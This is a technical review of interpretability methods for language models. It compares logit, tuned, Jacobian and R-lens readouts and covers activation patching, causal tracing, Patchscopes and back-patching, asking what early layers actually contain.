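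The developers also tested whether the model uses the directions that the R-lens finds. They took 30 multi-step questions and, at the second-to-last token of each, removed the part of the vector along the lens's direction for the intermediate concept. They did this in either the first half of the layers or all of them, and compared the accuracy of eight sampled answers before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the direction was removed only in the first half of the layers.

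These ablations show that the direction matters, but they don't show where it came from. If the starting vector of "sushi" already points toward Japan, and later layers rely on that, removing the "Japan" direction will hurt the answer just as much as if the model had computed that direction.

However, the choice of position answers part of the objection. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the second-to-last token is "originated", which has no particular link to Japan. If removing "Japan" there hurts the answer, attention must have brought the information from elsewhere, although it may have copied an association that "sushi" had from the start. The test is also much less precise about depth than the examples, because the first half of the layers includes many where the Jacobian lens already shows the concept. The damage may therefore come from layer 20 rather than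 layer 2.

Removing an unrelated direction would also be a useful control, because removing a direction that many concepts share would disrupt any answer. Wang and Reid ran this control for the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B. When they removed the direction of a concept named in the prompt, 72 percent of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 100 percent when they removed the direction of an unrelated word. A similar control for the R-lens, restricted to the first few layers and to the token where the concept appears, would directly test the claim about early content.

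The R-lens reveals less at other early positions. After "fourth" in the planet prompt, it gives "fifth", and after "color", it gives a Chinese phrase meaning "of color". At layer 6, as the model processes the question, it gives a Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?". These readouts make much more sense than "valea", but they mostly restate the current word or the kind of question. They give no sign that the model has identified Mars.

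### Images that arrive already processed

When the input is text, it is unclear whether an early layer contains a concept at all. Images can reduce this uncertainty, because a vision encoder processes them before the language model's first layer. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained a small adapter between the two and left the language model unchanged.

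On a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" almost everywhere in the early layers, and began to rank "dog" higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With a Jacobian lens, the dog's patches gave "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while the grass still gave "grass". In a stricter test with photographs of dogs and cats, the Jacobian lens distinguished the two from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and in most of those layers it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on photographs of cats.

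A Jacobian lens can therefore work across nearly 80 layers, and distance alone does not make it fail. But this test was easier than reading "Mars" from a text. It compared only two words rather than the whole vocabulary, and Lee and colleagues averaged the lens's directions over 23 images, which gave much more similar contexts than a thousand assorted texts would. By Ostrow and colleagues' account, there is less cancellation when contexts are more similar.

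The directions also affected the model's answers. Lee and colleagues added the "cat" direction, scaled to a fifth of the vectors' average length, to the image positions of dog pictures. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Random directions, the unembedding's own direction for "cat", and the average difference between cat and dog images each had this effect at most once.

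Lee and colleagues conclude that the adapter outputs finished concepts and the language model only translates them into its vocabulary. They also cite a linear probe on the adapter's output that separates objects from their backgrounds with an AUROC of 0.96. But this separation does not require identifying an object as a dog. As with "sushi", the Jacobian also includes what the later layers do. It would give "dog" a high score at the first layer even if the vector encoded only fur and ears, as long as the later layers reliably convert those features to "dog".

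The same approach largely failed on three smaller Qwen3 language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 8- and 14-billion versions, the lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly, and worse at later layers. In the smallest, it distinguished them only in the last few layers. Adding the directions changed at most one answer in twelve.

Yet these models named the animals correctly. All their information about a picture entered through the image positions at the first layer, so it was present there even though the Jacobian lens missed most of it. This is the clearest case of a readout being blank when the information is present. It does not prove that the first layer held the concept "dog", because the smaller models may have had to compute that concept from simpler visual features. Lee and colleagues also caution against attributing the difference to GLM's size, since the models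 come from different families and were trained on different tasks.

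## Whether a fitted readout reports the layer or its own guess

The tuned lens often gives sensible words at early layers where the logit lens gives fragments. This could be because those layers hold their content in other coordinates and the translator converts it into readable form. But researchers train the translator to match the model's final output, so it can also learn which words the model tends to produce and supply them whatever the layer contains. We would expect this if early layers have not formed their content yet.

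### A correction that is the same for every text

Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that different lenses read as each token in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Through the first third of the model (layers 0 to 33 on their scale), the tuned lens's directions and the logit lens's had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Yet the two lenses almost never agreed on the top word, and their outputs differed widely. Almost all of that difference came from the bias vector in the tuned lens's translator. When the researchers removed it, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero.

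The translator's matrix was therefore close to the identity in these layers. The tuned lens still predicted the model's output better than the logit lens, but only because it added the same vector to every state, and that vector contains no information about any particular text.

The two-token model shows how this can happen. Its early layer stores Paris as (0, 3) and Rome as (−3, 0), and the logit lens reads both as Rome. Suppose a translator keeps the identity matrix and adds the bias (4, 0). The states become (4, 3) and (1, 0). Paris now scores one point above Rome in both, so both give Paris a probability of

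$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73$$

Suppose also that the model's final prediction is always certain, and that it is Paris in 73 percent of texts. The average KL divergence between that prediction and the lens's output is then 2.24 for the logit lens and 0.58 with the bias added. The quarter turn, which distinguishes the cities, reduces it to 0.05. Adding the bias therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, even though the resulting lens cannot distinguish Paris from Rome.

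In the two-token model, further training would reach the quarter turn, because that lowers the loss further. The matrix in Sonnet 4.5 may have stayed near the identity because training normally starts there and stopped before the matrix had moved far. It is also possible that no other linear map would have lowered the loss further, but this is hard to believe, since even the current token helps to predict the next one.

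Other tuned lenses clearly do use the input. Those of Lombardo and colleagues ranked the token the model finally predicted first at 20 to 35 percent of positions, even in the earliest layers. A constant readout always has the same top word, so it can match only when the model predicts that word. Even "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of ordinary text. The result for Sonnet 4.5 shows that a tuned lens can get its whole early advantage from a constant, but not that every tuned lens does.

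### Common words as the model's first guess

Gupta and colleagues attribute the tuned lens's early output to the model itself. They gave four open models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the lens's top word at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top word was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, although these tokens made up only 33 percent of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, almost 80 percent of these early choices had changed. They conclude that the model starts with a statistical guess, because its early layers have gathered little context, and refines it later.

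They also tested whether the common words were an artifact of training the lens. In one test, the average probability the lens gave each token matched the average in the model's final output, so the lens was not inflating common words. But training pushes the bias towards this match whether or not the layer contains a guess. In the two-token model, the constant readout gives Paris the correct average probability of 0.73 and still ranks it first every time. An uncertain forecast ranks the most common word first far more often than that word occurs, which is enough to explain a gap like the one between 75 and 33 percent.

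A second test is more convincing. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much influence as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top word in the early layers, though a bias fitted mainly to other words would not obviously favor it. However, the lens can raise a word's score only through the model's own unembedding. If common words have similar directions there, a bias that raises "a" and "of", which the test left at full weight, will also raise "the".

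Gupta and colleagues also argue that an artifact of training should appear at every layer, because every translator is trained with the same loss, whereas common words dominate only the early layers. But that loss favors predicting common words only where the translator can't make a better prediction from the layer, so an artifact would follow the same pattern.

Some of their other results are open to the same doubt. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the readout at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The researchers infer that easy words need less computation. But a lens that shows "the" on every text would give a similar result, because it is right from the start whenever the answer is "the".

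Their results on longer answers are harder to explain this way. When Pythia 6.9B gives a correct three-token answer, like "New York City", the third token emerges at around layer 12 of 32 and the first only at around layer 27. No fixed list of common words would produce "City", so by layer 12 the lens's output must depend on the text, even if only on the previous word.

Gupta and colleagues checked the middle layers with a method that does not depend on the lens. They copied vectors from a sentiment question, whose possible answers were "positive" and "negative", into a multiple-choice question with lettered answers. When they copied vectors from an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the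 top. The lens evidently reflects something real in the model at that depth, but the check does not cover the common words at layer 1.

### How to tell the two apart

Under both interpretations, the tuned lens's early output consists mostly of common words. Both are also compatible with the model favoring those words, because the bias stands in for the average output of the later layers. They differ on whether the early vector already contains the guess.

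| | The guess is in the layer | The translator supplies the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bias and keep the matrix | Common words remain | Common words disappear |
| Give the lens a vector of zeros | Common words disappear | Common words remain |
| Apply the logit lens | Common words appear only if the layer uses the output directions | Common words do not appear |

In Sonnet 4.5, removing the bias turned the tuned lens back into the logit lens, which is evidence that the guess came from the translator rather than the layer. In the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the logit lens mostly shows rare tokens at early layers, which is consistent with either explanation. The translators they used are public, so anyone could repeat the bias-removal test on those models.

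Even if the guess is in the layer, it may contain little information about the text. A fair test of an early readout would compare it with the best constant prediction and with a table of the tokens that usually follow the current one. The lenses of Lombardo and colleagues almost certainly beat the constant, but it is less clear whether they beat the table, since Chang and Bergen found that most of this word-to-word prediction happens in the first layer.

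### Skipping ahead to the answer

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens responds to the text but tends to show the answer too soon. On the planet prompt, it gives "red" from layer 38 onward, where the Jacobian lens shows "color" and then "Mars" before "red". On the fluorescent protein sequence, it gives the next letter. On a line of poetry, it gives whitespace, because a line break comes next.

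Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead. They suggest that the lens detects what kind of token the answer will be and then shows the most likely token of that kind. "Mars" appears further down the list at some layers, so the lens can detect it, but predictions of the output rank higher.

Changing the prompt could show whether "red" at layer 38 is a guess. If the lens also gave "red" for a prompt about the third planet, it would be producing a likely color regardless of the planet. If it gave "blue", the layer would already hold information identifying the planet, and the lens would have converted that into the planet's color.

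Training a lens to match the output is especially unhelpful when the model is avoiding a word. Wang and Reid asked a model to think of a sport without naming it, and it wrote about a boot striking "a sphere". At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. A lens that perfectly matched the model's next-token predictions would not have shown the sport either, because the model was avoiding its name.

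### Why the score decides which lens wins

In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens agrees best with the model's next-token prediction at every depth, and the Jacobian lens agrees least at most depths. The order is reversed for recovering intermediate concepts.

To measure recovery, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts: multi-step facts, associations, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling errors. They counted how often the concept was among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, for many values of $k$, and combined the results into a score that reaches 1 if the concept always ranks first. The Jacobian lens scored slightly higher than the logit lens on facts and associations and much higher on the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

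In those two sets, the researchers read the associations at a period and the rhymes at a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. The tuned lens is built to predict the next token, so we should not expect it to show "fame" or "dog" there. Its failure on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about whether some matrix could read the concept from the layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by intervening on their directions. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens and the tuned lens as largely useless for interventions. That seems too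 strong if their directions have half the effect, but the Jacobian lens clearly works better for this purpose.

Neither score is enough to determine what an early layer contains. A lens can score higher on next-token agreement by supplying common words, and the recovery score does not depend on the layer at which a lens finds the concept.

### Why regression brings in the answer

In a commentary published by Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, proposes a reason why the Jacobian lens skips ahead less than the tuned lens. He treats the tuned lens as a form of regression, which estimates what the model will represent at the end from what it represents now. If thinking about basketball usually leads to other thoughts later, regression includes those thoughts in the readout. A Jacobian instead measures what the model would become more likely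 to say if the basketball direction were very slightly stronger. Such a small change does not trigger further retrieval, so the readout should contain only what is already there.

For example, suppose a layer's vector contains a number $m$, which is 1 if the model has worked out that the planet is Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers pass $m$ on unchanged as the score for "Mars" and add 1 to the score for "red" whenever $m$ is above one half. Across many texts, both scores rise by 1 when $m$ goes from 0 to 1, so regression shows "red" as strongly as "Mars". But a tiny change to $m$ from either 0 or 1 doesn't cross the threshold. The derivative is therefore 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red", so the Jacobian lens shows only "Mars".

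This works because $m$ is never close to the threshold. If $m$ were Gaussian, some texts would put it right at the threshold of one half, where a tiny change switches "red" on. Averaged over all texts, these few very steep slopes would equal the regression slope exactly. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* covers this Gaussian case. Nanda's argument therefore needs the model's states to be far from Gaussian, as Ostrow and colleagues say they are.

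Gurnee and colleagues tested this with another readout, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the layer's vectors at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and adjusted for the covariance. If the states were Gaussian, the result would approximate the Jacobian lens's direction for the word. In practice, the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, much as the tuned lens does.

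Yet the template lens recovered single-token intermediate concepts about as well as the Jacobian lens did. A lens fitted to upcoming words can evidently still find the concepts that come before them. The template lens may have done better than the tuned lens because its vocabulary contains only words, so whitespace and punctuation cannot outrank the concept.

The comparison is also confused by a difference in targets, because the tuned lens learns to predict only the next token, while the Jacobian lens averages effects on all later positions. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position recovered intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens. Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage may therefore come from including later positions rather than from using derivatives. Training a tuned lens on later tokens would show how much of the advantage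 comes from the choice of target.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer method, the J++ lens, that combines the two approaches. It sorts a layer's vectors into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. It also uses the R-lens's modified backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. The learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts, so they have much less room to learn the model's answers than a full matrix does.

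### The failed replication on GPT-2

The failed attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens's results on GPT-2 shows how easily common words can distort a comparison. The experimenter took the model's top next token on 60 prompts and checked where the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked it. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the ranks were 220 and 221.

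Increasing the number of texts used to compute the Jacobian from 30 to 150 barely changed the results. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text, where GPT-2's vectors can be unusually large, improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

These ranks partly reflect how common each token is. GPT-2's last steps add the same set of scores to both lenses on every text, and those scores correlate at 0.66 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. Subtracting them worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent success there came from a constant that favors common tokens, as the tuned lens's did in Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which was still worse than the logit lens's.

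Gupta and colleagues found that the 100 most common tokens make up less than half of ordinary text and the 1,000 most common more than half. A list of tokens sorted by frequency would therefore give the next token a median rank between 100 and 1,000 without using any information from the layer. The Jacobian lens's best early rank of about 400 is in that range.

The experimenter nearly reported a false success for the same reason. With all but the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries set to zero, the Jacobian lens won on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But the experimenter then looked at the words and found a problem that the ranks had hidden. Across all 60 prompts, the lens's top word was always one of the same nine tokens, and its top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the matrix's remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

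One objection to the replication is that it used tiny models, with at most 355 million parameters, and that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Another is that it mainly measured how well the readouts recovered the next token, and the Jacobian lens also comes last on that measure in Sonnet 4.5. A test with known intermediate concepts would be fairer, although a model as small as GPT-2 may form few of them.

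The second reply does not explain all the results, because the experimenter also scored tokens up to five places ahead, where a lens designed to detect future words should do better. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave these tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the factor ranged from about 140 for tokens one place ahead to about 1,400 for tokens five places ahead.

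A separate analysis of GPT-2 medium suggests that the problem comes partly from how the matrix weights its directions. A few directions, which mostly carry grammar and punctuation, amplified their input about ten times as much as the residual stream's direct path does. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which blends the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12, the blend scored 0.294, slightly above the 0.275 of the logit lens alone.

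Nanda's team reproduced several of the original findings in Qwen3.6-27B, using only 25 texts to compute the Jacobian. So the lens works outside Anthropic's models, and its failure on GPT-2 is probably due to the size or structure of the GPT-2 models.

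## What patching at different layers shows

A lens may miss information that is present in a layer, or produce a sensible readout that comes from its own matrix. Activation patching avoids both problems because it tests how a vector affects the model's own output. If copying a vector from one run into another changes the answer, the later layers use something in that vector, even if no lens can decode it. It is harder to establish what they use, because a vector that carries only the words of the prompt can also change the answer.

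### Measuring a patch

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one vector copied from the Eiffel Tower run. Let $m$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The normalized patching effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

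The "clean" run is the Eiffel Tower run, which supplies the vector, and the "corrupted" run is the Colosseum run, which receives it. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If $m$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the effect is 0.5.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this difference between two scores over the probability of "Paris" alone. A probability cannot fall below zero, so using it alone can obscure components that work against the right answer.

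*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with these two prompts. At layer 20, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower". Copying that vector into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Repeating the patch for every layer and token gives a grid of effects, with one row per token and one column per layer. On factual prompts, the effects are usually strong at the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt ("of") in the late layers.

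### A model with two positions

A very simple model reproduces this pattern. Let $s_\ell$ be the state at the subject after layer $\ell$, and $t_\ell$ the state at the last token. Each is a single number, with 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The subject holds its city from the start. The last token holds 0 until layer $k$, where attention copies the city from the subject:

$$t_\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell < k \\ s_{k-1} & \text{if } \ell \geq k \end{cases}$$

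The output $m$ is the last token's final value, so it is 1 in the Eiffel Tower run and −1 in the Colosseum run.

If the subject is changed from −1 to 1 before layer $k$, layer $k$ copies a 1 and the effect is $(1+1)/(1+1) = 1$. The same change after layer $k$ doesn't affect the output, because layer $k$ has already copied the −1. At the last token, a patch before layer $k$ replaces 0 with 0, while a patch from layer $k$ onward replaces −1 with 1.

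| Position patched | Effect before layer $k$ | Effect from layer $k$ onward |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 1 |

The sharp change at layer $k$ shows where information about the city moves from one position to the other, not where it becomes readable. Because a patch puts the vector back into the layer it came from, every number in the table would stay the same in nostalgebraist's imaginary version of GPT-2, whose rotated vectors the logit lens can't read.

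The effects of two patches at the edges of the grid are also fixed in advance, at 1 in any model. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its token and position, so replacing all of them is the same as entering the other prompt. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the last token's vector alone, so replacing that vector replaces the output. A strong effect at the first layers therefore does not show that the model has already computed "Paris" there.

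Real models copy information over several layers instead of one. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged vectors between a base model and its fine-tuned version while both processed the same text. From layer 14 onward, exchanging the vectors at the text's positions had no effect in either direction. The positions after the text carried the difference between the two models from layer 12 onward. Below layer 12, the difference was spread over several positions.

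The same experiment shows that mixing two runs can create effects found in neither. With the fine-tuned model's vectors inserted after the text at layer 12, the base model scored −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04. An effect above 1 can also come from a coding error. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches to StableLM-2 gave effects above 1 at every layer, even the first, because the code had mismatched the layers and each patch inserted a nearly finished vector.

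### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made grids of this kind for GPT-2 XL, using a method they called causal tracing. Their prompts were statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt, then restored one vector at a time from the clean run.

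Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop. Vectors at the prompt's last token had strong effects in the late layers, as the two-position model predicts.

In the two-position model the subject matters most from the start, but here its effect peaks at layer 15. One likely reason is that the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" cannot identify the whole name until the model has combined the tokens over several layers, a process called detokenization.

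Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of an early vector depends on later MLPs. They restored the vector at the subject but fixed the outputs of the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The early vectors evidently identify the subject, and the MLPs in the middle layers turn this into something the rest of the model can use to answer. This supports the view that early layers contain everything the model needs to retrieve the fact but have not yet formed it.

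*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later found the same two sites when it traced facts in four models, including some diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the early site was at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and the late site was at the answer position, mainly in attention. The peak at the early site was weaker in the diffusion models.

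### How far the method determines the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiments on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Adding noise to the subject gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

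They suspect that noise disrupts the model because the model never received such vectors in training. They tested this on sentences that GPT-2 small has to complete by repeating one of two names, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The heads that copy the name normally give "Mary" 58 percent of their attention. With noise on the second "John", the heads gave "Mary" 26 percent and the first "John" 21 percent. The noise removed the information at that position and also damaged the process that uses it.

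Noise may also exaggerate the early site's importance because it removes even the information that the subject is a landmark. Restoring that information alone could make "Seattle" more likely. Swapping one landmark for another keeps the category the same, so patching measures only the effect of what distinguishes the two.

Patching several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. A single MLP adds so little that Meng and colleagues restored several neighboring ones at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each MLP separately and summing the effects. Joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. A peak found with a ten-layer window is therefore a combined effect of those layers, and single-layer patches gave only a weak peak at layer 15. This criticism applies to the claim that particular MLPs hold a fact,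 but less to the basic grid, because restoring a whole residual vector needs no window.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used their results to choose a layer to edit. Their method, ROME, rewrites the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. If tracing finds the layer where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there.

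*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing effects predict edit success, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in that model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

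Part of the reason is that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got a similar result with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

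They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, but not where to intervene to change it. An edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates over many others. The same distinction applies to lenses, because a concept may form at a different layer from the one where it can be changed.

Causal tracing can place the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded, which casts doubt on assigning a fact to a single layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

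The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 are identical through the word "Tower". If the model attends only backward, the clean vectors at "Tower" are identical at every layer too. The model therefore cannot have retrieved the fact at that word four layers later in one prompt than in the other. Apart from chance differences in the noise, the four-layer gap must come from how the model uses the fact at later words.

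### Patching into a different prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned patching into a readout. The researchers take a vector from one prompt and insert it into another that encourages the model to describe it. For example, the second prompt may list several names with short descriptions and end in "x". They replace the vector at "x" with the one they want to read, and the model writes a description.

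The source layer, which supplies the vector, can differ from the target layer, which receives it. The logit lens is the special case where the target is the final layer, so only the unembedding remains. With an earlier target, the model's later layers process the vector, and the readout can include several words.

When a vector is patched into the same layer it came from, it is already in the coordinates that the next layer uses, and no matrix has to approximate the later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this version to read the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its last token in Vicuna 13B. Vectors from layers 1 and 2 gave "Country in the United Kingdom", those from layers 4 and 5 gave descriptions of a royal title, and the one from layer 6 gave Diana herself.

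When the test was repeated with 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects from a set of trivia questions, the descriptions became more like those in Wikipedia over about the first five layers. This is better evidence than a blank lens that the representation forms late, because the vector's coordinates can't explain the result. The second prompt also never mentions Diana, so if the model can't describe her, the vector at "Wales" probably doesn't identify her yet.

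Another test compared three methods of predicting the model's next token. In four models, the Patchscope beat the logit lens and a regression version of the tuned lens from layer 10 onward. In the first ten layers, all three did badly, and the Patchscope did no better than the logit lens.

A successful patch is harder to interpret than a failed one, because the later layers can add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the vector for a country into a prompt about its currency, and GPT-J named the currency 51 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a linear probe. The vector may have already contained the currency, or it may have contained only the country and the remaining layers supplied the currency.

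The scoring was also generous, counting an answer as correct if patching into any target layer produced it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did the same with Llama 3, which gave each source layer 32 chances to succeed. A high score therefore shows that some layer can use the vector, but not that the next layer does.

### Two-step questions

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) applied Patchscopes to questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon before it can answer "Yoko Ono". The researchers removed questions that the models could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

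The experiments covered six Llama and Pythia models. Patchscopes found Lennon, or the equivalent in other prompts, at the last token of "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of the cases the models answered correctly. In the five models with 32 to 40 layers, the name first appeared between layers 5 and 9 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token of the prompt between layers 13 and 17. Signs of information passing between the two positions first appeared, on average, 31 to 40 percent of the way through the models.

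When Biran and colleagues applied the unembedding to the same early vectors, the intermediate name was not among the top words. So the logit lens missed something that the model could extract. But as with the currency, the vector may not have contained the name itself. A vector that meant "the performer of Imagine" would be enough for the remaining layers to produce "John Lennon".

Success also depended on the combination of source and target layers. In Llama 2 13B, two groups of combinations worked, one with vectors from early layers and one with vectors from late layers. The late-layer vectors worked almost only when inserted after the final layer, where the unembedding decodes them directly.

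That second area is good evidence of coordinate mismatch. The late vectors must contain the name, because the unembedding can decode it. When they are inserted into earlier layers, many layers remain to process the name, but the model mostly fails to use it. The simplest explanation is that late layers write the name in directions that earlier layers don't read. The other failures are less informative. An early vector inserted into a late layer could fail because too few layers remain to process it, even if all the layers shared the same coordinates.

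### Moving a vector back

Biran and colleagues also used back-patching, in which they save a vector from a later layer, then rerun the prompt with that vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This gives the model more layers to finish its computation. They tried it on multi-step questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately.

For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and position, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The researchers take this as evidence that the intermediate name had emerged only after the layers that could have used it. The name also tended to appear later in questions the model got wrong than in those it got right.

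Back-patching could not work if each layer used entirely different coordinates. At the last token in Llama 2 13B, inserting vectors from the upper layers into the lower ones worked best, so these layers must share some directions. In Oskin's small models, however, concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. If every turn went the same way, a direction would be nearly perpendicular to its original after three layers, and patching across more layers than that should fail.

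However, the success rates count a question as corrected if any pair of layers works. A model with 40 layers has 780 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and trying them all might produce some right answers by chance. Inserting vectors of the same length from unrelated prompts would show how often this happens. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept the correct answer for every question the model had already answered correctly. This is a weak check, because only one pair had to keep the answer, and moving a vector back by one layer changes little.

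A failed patch between layers is just as easy to misread. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied models that have to remember sounds over several turns of a conversation. It took vectors from successful runs, at the layer where a probe worked best, and inserted them into failed runs. Inserting them eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. But the inserted vectors still contained the information at the earlier layer. The result shows that this layer could make little use of vectors from eight layers later, and a coordinate mismatch would also explain that.

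### Swapping the intermediate concept

Copying a whole vector moves everything in it, including the original words. To test whether a model uses a particular concept, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, changed only two directions. They took the Jacobian lens's directions for two words, $v_s$ and $v_t$, as the columns of a matrix $V$. The coordinates of a vector $h$ along them are $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

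$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for another of the same kind produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Wang and Reid report that similar interventions also change looped models' answers to match the new concept.

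Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept (such as "spider" for "ant") or the answer ("8" for "6") in different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer, and swapping it worked only by changing 8 to 6, the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

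An arithmetic problem shows the same order over more steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the Jacobian lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at around layer 71 of 100, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with activation patching that the model used each number at these depths. If a lens doesn't show 42 at layer 71, that is probably because the model hasn't multiplied yet.

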